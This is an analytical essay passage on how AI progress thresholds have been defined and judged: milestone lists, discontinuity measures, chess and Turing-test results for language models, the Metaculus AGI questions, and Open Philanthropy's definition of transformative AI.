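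Modis's method of merging the lists probably also made the line straighter. He sorted the dates into periods that grew longer towards the past, choosing their lengths so that each would contain one cluster. Taking one milestone from each period tends to space the milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Even fifteen people who compiled their lists independently could share a bias if they all lived at the same time. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2006) imagines a historian in 1525 looking back at Western book printing (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, so this historian might have expected history to converge around 1540. Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, had found a similar pattern of halving intervals that pointed to 2040. He warned readers to be skeptical of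 it because he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the convergence.

### What Modis later concluded

Modis never accepted Kurzweil's forecast. In 2002 he had fitted two curves to his milestones: an exponential, on which they keep coming faster, and an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the pace peaks and then falls. He preferred the logistic curve, with a peak around 1990. Twenty years later, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that the exponential had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. But he had no written rule for identifying milestones, and someone else might have included the smartphone, so this counts against the exponential only if one trusts his judgement.

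Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, reprints a passage he first published in 2012, conceding the main objection, that society's fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He now thinks this is only partly true. He argues that the very greatest events should survive in memory, and that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any of the highest importance.

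That defence applies to old events that compilers leave out, but not to recent ones that they overrate. In the 2012 passage, Modis wrote that someone had told him Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that anyone would think so in a thousand years. The latest milestone in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

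The peak has also moved. The 2025 paper adds AI as a milestone for 2023, about ten years earlier than the logistic curve had predicted, and so places the fastest change between the Internet and AI instead of around 1990. Both papers put the peak close to the time when Modis was writing, as we would expect if the date of compilation influenced the result. His new sources are hardly more independent than the old ones: three lists from the original study, a fourth from ChatGPT that Modis checked and edited, and a few suggestions from scientists who had already seen his list. By 2026 Modis was calling the approach a "heuristic indicator" instead of a precise measure.

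Other researchers still use the original milestones as data. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives the milestones' ages in years before 2020 but still lists the Internet as five years old, which would date it to 2015.

### Counting innovations per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, also counted historical events but concluded that innovation was in decline. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), he took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a reference book, *The History of Science and Technology*, and divided each year's count by the world's population. A curve fitted to the results peaked in 1873. Huebner concluded that the world had already reached about 85% of the technology that would ever be economically feasible, and projected that by 2024 the rate of innovation per person would fall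 below its highest level in the Dark Ages.

Recency bias is unlikely to explain this decline, because it would have made the latest decades look more innovative. The book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, for example. The decline depends much more on dividing by population. The book lists more events for the twentieth century than for the nineteenth, but population grew faster. World population grew by a factor of 3.77 between 1900 and 2000, so if every year had the same number of entries, innovation per person would have seemed to fall by almost three-quarters.

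Huebner recognised that much of the population growth was in poor countries that contributed few inventions, so he also counted American patents per American. This rate peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), it had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999, which makes it look less as if the rate was approaching a permanent limit.

*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) collected replies to Huebner for New Scientist. Kurzweil called Huebner's list arbitrary, though his own lists were open to the same complaint. John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, argued that a growing share of innovation happens inside computers, where people no longer notice it. A modern car looks much like an older one despite the computation used to design and build it. Huebner answered that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, it is probably a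 minor event.

His answer makes importance depend on what chroniclers happen to notice. The steady fall in the price of light would rank low by this measure, since most of it came from small improvements that no one would list as separate events. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation.

### Measuring sudden jumps

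AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took an approach close to Drexler's. It wanted to know how often technologies improve abruptly, as a guide to whether AI might. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in 2020, compares each new record with what the previous trend would have led people to expect. For a trend that grows by a steady amount each year, the rule is:

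**size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value**

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, the record has risen in five years by as much as the old rate would have raised it in 100, which is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large.

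The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, from 63 separate events. In many cases the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and, in the researchers' judgement, clearly outside the trend. One was the atomic bomb, which released thousands of times more energy for its weight than any earlier explosive, a jump of about 7,000 years. Jumps are probably rarer in technology generally than in this sample, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain them.

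The steamship Great Eastern shows how the method works and where it can mislead. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with British warships and estimated a jump of about 400 years. This estimate assumes that warships had been growing at a steady rate, but their growth had been accelerating. If the trend includes that acceleration, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

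The Great Eastern was also a commercial failure that lost money for years. Its owners never filled its holds, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. By contrast, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis after penicillin arrived. It also found none for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks, though it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. A sudden jump is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to matter. On average, the large, clear jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress in the trends the group studied.

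### What a list of milestones needs

The AI Impacts method is still clearly less prone to recency bias than a list of great events, because it compares a technology with its own past. People in 1900 and 2100 who applied the same rule to the same shipping records would calculate the same jump for the Great Eastern, though they might well disagree about whether it belonged among the great events of history.

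A list can identify milestones only if its compilers fix the selection rules beforehand and use a measure that doesn't depend on when they are writing. The rules must cover how large a change has to be and when several events count as one. Otherwise a compiler can reduce the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" while giving the twentieth separate entries for radio, flight and the transistor. A waiting period like IEEE's twenty-five years keeps out events that seem important only briefly, but it doesn't stop older events from being forgotten. A better check is to apply the rules as if writing at several different dates. The number of milestones between 1850 and 1900 should be the same whether someone counts them in 1930 or in 2026, unless new evidence about the period has emerged.

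Someone still has to choose what to measure, and the choice can decide the result. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years when measured by the time needed to send a short message across the ocean. But according to Grace, the cable took sixteen hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

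## Chess, the Turing test and a forecasting question built from tests

People who wanted a sign of machine intelligence mostly chose feats that take intelligence in humans, above all playing chess and holding a conversation. Machines can now do both, yet few people took either success as proof that machines think. People may keep raising the standard to protect their special status, or the tests may have been poor signs of intelligence, which became obvious only when a machine passed them. Psychology experiments somewhat support the first explanation, but the test results fit the second better. In 2020, a forecaster tried to avoid such arguments by combining several tests into one question with fixed wording. That question was still open in late 2026.

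### Chess

Strong human chess players plan ahead, weigh risks and anticipate their opponents, so people assumed that a machine able to beat them would have to do the same. On 11 May 1997, with their match tied, the world champion Garry Kasparov lost the sixth and last game to IBM's Deep Blue. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, he had never lost an official match before.

Chess then suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence, as Scientific American notes. Critics mainly objected to how computers had come to play so well. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) recounts one critic's disappointment that computer chess was mostly an achievement of computing power rather than thinking. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* extends the complaint to checkers and television quizzes, where machines had also beaten the best people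 by methods that seem nothing like human mental processes.

The complaint that Deep Blue did not think like a person has substance, although it can look like a standard that critics invented afterwards, since the match had no such rule. Chess skill suggests wider intelligence in people because people who play well can usually do many other difficult things. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its skill was not evidence of wider intelligence.

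### What Turing proposed and what he left open

Conversation is a broader test than chess, because a judge can ask about anything. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion" (quoted in *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, The New Atlantis). In his imitation game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, which both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person.

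Turing gave few of the details that a threshold needs. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning, but he didn't call this a pass mark. He also didn't say whether the judges should be experts or what they should gain by being right. His description of the game varies too, and in some passages the man and the machine both pretend to be women.

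Turing may not have wanted anyone to run the test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that he described several versions because he was using the imitation game to illustrate what digital computers might do rather than designing an experiment. Practical tests became common only in the early 1990s, when Hugh Loebner began a contest for chatbots. On this reading, later researchers turned a thought experiment into a threshold and had to supply the missing rules.

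### How language models passed

The clearest evidence that machines have passed the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results were first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. Judges chatted with the human and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

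They tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Two of the models sometimes played with a "persona" prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, a model received some background about the game and was told to convince the judge that it was human. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

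| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate of 50% means that judges did no better than chance. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above that in both groups, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Five minutes might have been too short for judges to identify the machines, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

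With a cut-off of 50%, the persona made the difference between passing and failing. Turing's prediction implies a lower cut-off, 30% of games won, which GPT-4.5 and Llama both reached overall without the persona. Among the undergraduates alone, they fell just short.

The prompt also raises the question of whether the model passed on its own or only together with the researchers who told it how to behave. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions, and a model with none would fail trivially by admitting it was an AI. They accept, though, that the models could not work out for themselves what would seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take".

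A newer model could work out how to pass as human with little guidance. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that their human players received and asked it to write its own prompt, adding only a rule about the length of answers. The games were in Finnish, and the researchers had registered a prediction that the model would fail, because models learn from far less Finnish text than English. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

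That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. A model can meet this condition more easily in a small study than in a large one. With 36 judges, the result is also consistent with judges in the wider population choosing correctly about two-thirds of the time. Jones and Bergen addressed this problem by including ELIZA, which judges could reliably identify as a machine, and by checking whether a model did better than chance. The Finnish study did not include a weak machine for comparison.

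### What the judges were looking for

Intelligence had little to do with the results. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but without a persona it won about as rarely. Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a player was human. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

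The two researchers conclude that the Turing test measures how human a machine seems, not directly how intelligent it is. The two were easy to confuse in 1950, when a machine might plausibly get arithmetic and chess wrong. To pass the test, a modern model has to give less knowledgeable answers than it could.

The test's baseline is also unstable, because judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines write, and that idea changes as they use chatbots more. In Finland, judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. If Finns learn that chatbots use slang too, the same model could fail with the same prompt. Judges also differ in what they know. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly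 about fear.

### The AI effect

The dismissal of such successes is called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*, wrote that every time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "that's not thinking".

The best-known statement of it comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, around 1970. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but *CV*, a page on Tesler's website, gives the original as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The original is about intelligence itself, while the usual version could be a remark about which projects researchers label as AI. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something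 else. Someone who reasons this way can never accept that a machine has crossed a threshold for intelligence, because each success changes the definition.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about AI changes what people consider essentially human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they listed twenty traits. Ten were traits AI shares to some degree, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division.

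About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than those who read about trees did. In another experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the traits humans share with AI, but participants who read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as those who read about trees did. The experiments therefore did not find the downgrading that McCorduck and Tesler described. Participants placed more value on what machines lack, which is a milder reaction than denying that a machine's achievement counts. Santoro and Monin also asked about being human rather than being intelligent, and they note in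 a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that they collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

*Defending humankind* reports a reaction closer to the one McCorduck described. In four experiments with 1,708 people, participants rated the same artwork as less creative when the label attributed it to an AI instead of a person. The bias was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative.

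### Defensive critics or poor tests

Some of the reaction to chess and the Turing test is probably defensive. A friend of the Scientific American writer suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. When the Turing test result appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one reader replied that nobody should say AI had passed until it passed under stricter conditions.

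But a person in 1995 would have had to rely on the same tests, without knowing how a machine could pass them and still lack other abilities. Critics also raised their main objection to the Turing test, that passing it would show only surface mimicry, long before any machine came close. Segersven and Henttonen trace this objection to papers from 1980 and 1981, so people who repeated it in 2025 were not changing their standard. Turing had left the test's conditions open, so the reader who wanted stricter ones was not breaking an agreed rule.

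The results from ELIZA and GPT-4o are a reason to doubt the Turing test, whatever one feels about human uniqueness, because a good measure of intelligence should be able to distinguish the two systems. The explanation that the tests were poor also accounts for why Deep Blue's victory changed so little outside chess. Critics may have been defensive and still been right about what the tests measured.

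If single tests are poor signs of general ability, one remedy is to require the same machine to pass several. A machine might pass any one test by a method that needs little intelligence, but it is less likely to pass all of them that way.

### A question made of four tests

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) uses this remedy. Metaculus is a forecasting platform that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. The question opened on 18 January 2020. Surveys of AI researchers had produced dates for human-level AI ranging from 2040 to well past 2100, and according to the background text on Metaculus, the question was meant to narrow that range. It counts an AI system as weakly general if it meets four conditions:

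- **Conversation.** It consistently passes a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, which Loebner's contest offered for a program that judges could not tell from a person by text.
- **Common sense.** It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical item asks what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
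- **Mathematics.** It does as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. It must work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- **A video game.** It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

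A single unified system must meet all four conditions, so a developer cannot combine separate specialist programs, each as narrow as a chess program. The definition is based on capability, since it doesn't require anyone to use the system. The baseline is a typical college-educated person, who should find every condition easy to meet.

Most observers now think that AI has met the first three conditions. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026, as Blockchain News reported, that only the Atari game was left. The evidence on conversation is good, but the Loebner contest has ended, so nobody can settle the point by winning the prize. Language models can easily reach the required mathematics score, but their training text from the web probably includes far more than ten SAT exams. On a strict reading, a developer might have to train a model specially to meet that condition.

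Montezuma's Revenge was hard for the game-playing programs of the 2010s because they learned by trial and error, and a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. Anthony, the user who wrote the question, had already asked about the game on its own in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge* (2017). When that earlier question closed in August 2018, forecasters still expected an AI to reach competency soon, in June 2019.

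Specialised programs learned to explore the game, but with far more than 100 hours of practice, and they could not hold a conversation or sit an exam. General-purpose models have the opposite problem, and there is little sign that their developers have tried to solve it, since there is no commercial demand for playing an old Atari game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist's account of testing OpenAI's Operator in 2025, reports that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, so models of that time might well have failed. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games make a failure by the best models of late 2026 less likely, but those results don't meet the condition either.

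In 2020, a program that learned an Atari game normally started with no knowledge of it, but a language model has probably read complete guides to Montezuma's Revenge. The question limits how long the system may play, but not how much it may have read, so anyone judging an attempt would also have to decide whether a model that follows a remembered guide has learned the game.

### The stricter question

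In August 2020, Metaculus opened a harder companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires the system to have abilities that at least some humans have, rather than ones that a typical graduate would find easy. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the question's wording.

The Turing test in this question lasts two hours and allows images and audio as well as text. It is also "adversarial", meaning the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. This could make a large difference, because Jones and Bergen found that judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few thought to do so.

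The system must also be able to control a robot well enough to build a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on a broad set of knowledge questions and meet a similar standard on programming problems. Much like Montezuma's Revenge, the model car tests an ability that progress in language alone does not necessarily bring.

For the Turing test and the car, one demonstration, or something "sufficiently similar", is enough. Metaculus administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. The question's wording is less precise so that it can still be resolved if nobody runs exactly the demonstration it describes.

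### How a forecast can recede while AI improves

In early 2020, the community expected weakly general AI around 2050. Its median forecast later fell to January 2026, as The Decoder reported. Then the forecast began to move later again. The table shows the medians for both questions.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
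| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From June 2025 to June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus always put weakly general AI roughly two years away. They may still have been taking into account how quickly AI improved over that period.

Part of the movement can come simply from time passing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the event happens in 2025, 20% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 20% later. The median falls in the middle of 2026. If 2025 passes without the event, the forecaster drops that 40% and rescales the rest, leaving one-third each for 2026, 2027 and later. The median is now in the middle of 2027, a year later than before, although the forecaster has learned only that the event did not happen in 2025.

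The date also depends on which of the four conditions is met last. Progress in mathematics doesn't bring it closer if nobody runs the Atari test. Once AI has met the other three conditions, a forecast for "weakly general AI" is largely a forecast of when someone will get a general model through Montezuma's Revenge and publish the result. That depends on developers' priorities as well as on what AI can do.

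The latest medians on Metaculus are earlier again, by nearly ten months for weakly general AI and more than two years for general AI. The uncertainty is still wide, and forecasters give a one-in-four chance that even the weaker system arrives after 1 November 2029. The shifts in the median are at least as likely to reflect forecasters changing their minds about one of the tests, an old video game, as AI slowing down in 2025 and speeding up in 2026. People often take the median as a forecast of AGI, which could lead them to the second explanation.

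### What fixed wording protects against

The Metaculus question has avoided the argument that followed Deep Blue because its conditions are fixed. Nobody can add one because the first three turned out to be easier than expected, or remove the fourth because it has become inconvenient. The hobbyist who tested Operator thought the question "seems resolved in spirit", yet it stayed open. Sceptics will likewise have to accept the result if a system meets the conditions.

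An alternative is to let experts judge when the time comes. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, a question on a play-money betting site, took its idea from Metaculus but required industry experts to agree that AI had reached that level. Two users interpreted the question differently. One wanted to bet but rejected the expert rule because they considered industry experts biased. The other, still applying the Metaculus conditions, had bet against, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the need for a unified system.

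However, fixed wording does not make the conditions good signs of general intelligence. The Turing condition has the weakness that ELIZA exposed, and the three other tests only partly make up for it. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would decide that the system that satisfies even the stricter question isn't really AGI. Very few people took part, but their doubt is reasonable, because conditions labelled "AGI" can measure much less than general intelligence.

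The author also could not foresee in 2020 how developers would build AI. The limits on SAT exams and hours of play made sense for programs trained on one task at a time. They fit poorly with models trained on much of the web, and changing them now would restart the argument that the wording was supposed to settle.

The question also relies on someone choosing to run the tests. Under the Metaculus wording, a model that could already explore all 24 rooms would not count until somebody tested it. Whoever writes a threshold can easily fix this by naming an organisation to run the tests and paying for the testing. ARC Prize runs its own tests on new models, so the results can be known even if a developer has no interest in testing.

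## The 2016 definition of transformative AI

A machine could meet every condition in the Metaculus question without having any effect outside the test. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) proposed classifying advanced AI by its effect on the world. He called the kind he cared about "transformative AI" and compared its effects to the largest changes in human history. People in AI policy adopted the term, but it is hard to say when it applies because historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution and when it became unstoppable.

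### A scale for choosing what to fund

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks of AI a priority. The organisation judged a cause partly by how many people it affected and how deeply. Because it was willing to fund long shots, it also considered how large the effect could be in the most extreme case. For American policy, that was a change worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky wanted a scale that went higher, so he asked which developments in history had mattered most and whether AI could match them. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he thought had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

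The same scale applies to developments other than AI. Karnofsky also considered radical advances in biology, very cheap clean energy, new manufacturing methods, and global catastrophes. He concluded that few of them, apart from pandemics, were much more likely than transformative AI in the next twenty years. He could not have made that comparison with a definition based on human intelligence.

The existing terms all compared machines with people. "Superintelligence" meant an intellect far beyond human ability in nearly every field, "AGI" meant a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, and "high-level machine intelligence" meant a system that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Karnofsky wanted to avoid questions such as whether AI would be conscious, and to include systems that lacked many human abilities. For example, an AI that could read scientific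 papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it were useless at most jobs.

A broader definition is also likely to be met sooner. Karnofsky cited a survey that asked leading AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence would have a 10% chance of having arrived. Their median answer was 2024 and their mean was 2034. Nearly anything that met that stricter definition would probably be transformative too, so he counted the survey as some support for his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He gave it little weight because he thought the researchers had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic.

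### Two definitions

Karnofsky's first definition, which he called rough and conceptual, is AI that "precipitates a transition" at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits one or more of three descriptions:

- **AI scientists.** AI systems can do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology. People eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
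- **Most jobs.** AI systems can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of its wages.
- **AI-centred technology.** A technology that is itself built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Only the description based on jobs is purely about capability, and because it refers to a fixed year, it can be used as a measure on its own. The description of AI scientists starts with a capability but also requires a judgment about the historical effects of what they develop. For example, if AI systems can do all the work of designing a new source of energy, they count as transformative only if that source later radically changes the economy. That depends in turn on building costs, permits and competing technologies.

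The "main driver" of a transition can be hard to identify even with hindsight. People widely credit steam with the Industrial Revolution, but Crafts found that it contributed little to the acceleration in British labour productivity. Steam passes Karnofsky's test if we judge it by reputation, but may fail if we judge it by growth accounting. People could disagree in the same way about whether an AI was transformative if it contributed as much to the next transition as steam did to the last.

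Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. If AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 but laws or public distrust kept it out of workplaces, it would meet the detailed definition without having caused a transition. Conversely, AI that always needed human partners could speed up research enough to cause a transition, but it would not fit the description of AI scientists, who need no help. Karnofsky thought that anything that met the detailed definition would quite probably meet the rough one. He offered the detailed version to help people judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived, and did not name anyone to settle disagreements.

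### Comparable to which industrial revolution

Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019) acknowledged in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, unless they already knew the organisation's work. He found this understandable because politicians and business leaders were then talking about a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change.

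Muehlhauser meant a change as large as the one after 1800 in his six measures of human well-being. The supposed second and third industrial revolutions don't stand out as separate events in those measures, so someone who counts computers as the third, and expects the fourth to be about as large, will expect a smaller change than he meant.

Scholars also divide the period in different ways. Robert Ayres counted five technological transformations since 1770, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, summarise:

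| Period | Transformation |
|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | From water power to large-scale use of coal |
| 1825–1850 | Steam power in textiles and railways |
| 1860–1900 | Steel, mechanised manufacturing, electric light, telephones and motors |
| 1930–1950 | Synthetic materials and electronics |
| From 1980 | Computers combined with telecommunications |

Ayres treated the first two rows together as the first industrial revolution. A change the size of one row is much smaller than a change the size of the whole table, but a reader could call either comparable to an industrial revolution.

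Karnofsky's definition has no rule for where one transition ends and the next begins. In Muehlhauser's figures, world GDP per person grew far more in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, yet he treats the two centuries as a single transition. Someone who separated them could argue that the twentieth-century transition was larger, and that electricity or computers had therefore already precipitated a change of the size Karnofsky described.

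Other writers loosened the term further. In 2018, the political scientist Allan Dafoe defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that this only shifts the problem to defining "radical". The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds the term used for anything from modest reorganisation of industries, including effects AI already has, to what Karnofsky meant by it.

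Coefficient Giving still has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. In *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026), one of its deputy directors told family and friends that AI could transform the world in the coming years. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes "AI will be transformative" as a fairly mainstream view. But some of the people who now agree with that sentence may expect a change as large as the Internet, and others one as large as the Industrial Revolution.

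### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to remove this ambiguity by dividing the concept into levels. The 2019 version of their paper has two levels, transformative AI and radically transformative AI, and a later version adds a narrower level below them.

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one important domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons |
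| Transformative | Most of society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The basic conditions of human life | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's definition matches only the radical level. The division is sensible, but it gives "transformative AI" a second, less demanding meaning, so readers now have to check which one a writer intends.

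The two researchers describe the differences along three dimensions. Generality is how much of life a change affects, fundamentality is how basic the affected parts are, and extremity is how large and fast the change is. Nuclear weapons changed the calculations of great powers suddenly and fundamentally, but affected fewer parts of life than electricity did. The agricultural and industrial revolutions rank very high on all three dimensions. Nobody has put a scale on any of them, so they help people explain what they mean but don't define where one level ends and the next begins.

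A technology can also move up a level long after its invention. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that the agricultural and industrial revolutions grew out of the domestication of plants and steam power, which were at first only transformative. Early steam power may not have reached even that level. It was still concentrated in a few industries a century after Watt's patent, and an observer at that time might have called it narrowly transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that they can only guess which kinds of AI belong at each level, because the levels depend on what happens to society.

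Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI policy researchers have concentrated too much on radical change that arrives with little warning. They consider a direct jump to that level of change very unlikely and expect less extreme transformations to come first. These could still cause catastrophes, for example by making biological or nuclear weapons more dangerous.

### Whether anyone can recognise irreversible change

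At every level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main criterion is that the change is irreversible, or in the later version "practically irreversible". A change meets this criterion if society has become so committed to one path that leaving it would be extremely difficult, even if reversal is still possible in principle. *Components of strategic clarity*, part of a draft report on AI governance, also adopts the criterion, combining "extreme and practically irreversible effects" with the comparison to the Industrial Revolution.

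The criterion usefully separates lasting change from temporary disruption, such as the Second World War's effect on world population. But it needs the three dimensions as well, because minor changes can also last. Few would call the QWERTY keyboard a turning point in history, yet the layout, patented for typewriters in 1878, is still the standard. Many people now think it a poor layout, but so many people and products depend on it that a switch is unlikely.

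People can estimate how hard a change would be to reverse now, though they cannot observe at the time that it will never be reversed. The estimate depends on how many people rely on the change, whether the old equipment and skills survive, and whether anyone has both the power and the desire to go back. It is easiest to make when the change consists of new knowledge. After the bombing of Hiroshima, governments could dismantle nuclear weapons, but they could not make the world forget that such weapons were possible. When a technology spreads slowly, it becomes harder to reverse only gradually, so there is no definite point at which it becomes "practically irreversible".

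The estimate can also turn out wrong because later inventions make reversal easier. In 1907, British factories depended so heavily on steam engines that a plan to run them without steam would have looked hopeless. Factory owners later replaced the engines with electric motors, so the reliance on steam engines proved reversible even though the reliance on powered machinery did not. Anyone applying the criterion therefore has to specify which change they mean.

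AI could upset such judgements on a larger scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's later version gives the example of economic inequalities left by colonialism, which long seemed almost impossible to remove. Radically transformative AI might erase or further entrench them. Whether a change is practically irreversible depends on the means people have at the time, and the most powerful AI would alter those means. The criterion works reasonably well for looking back over a century or two. To use it sooner, a judge would need to specify a cost and a period, for example by counting a change as irreversible if no government could afford to undo it within twenty years.

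### Which AI precipitates the transition

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a large and irreversible transition, they could still disagree about which AI had precipitated it. Suppose the AI of 2025, with no further improvement, would cause such a transition in ten years, and the AI of 2026 would cause it in one. If developers build both, the transition comes in 2027.

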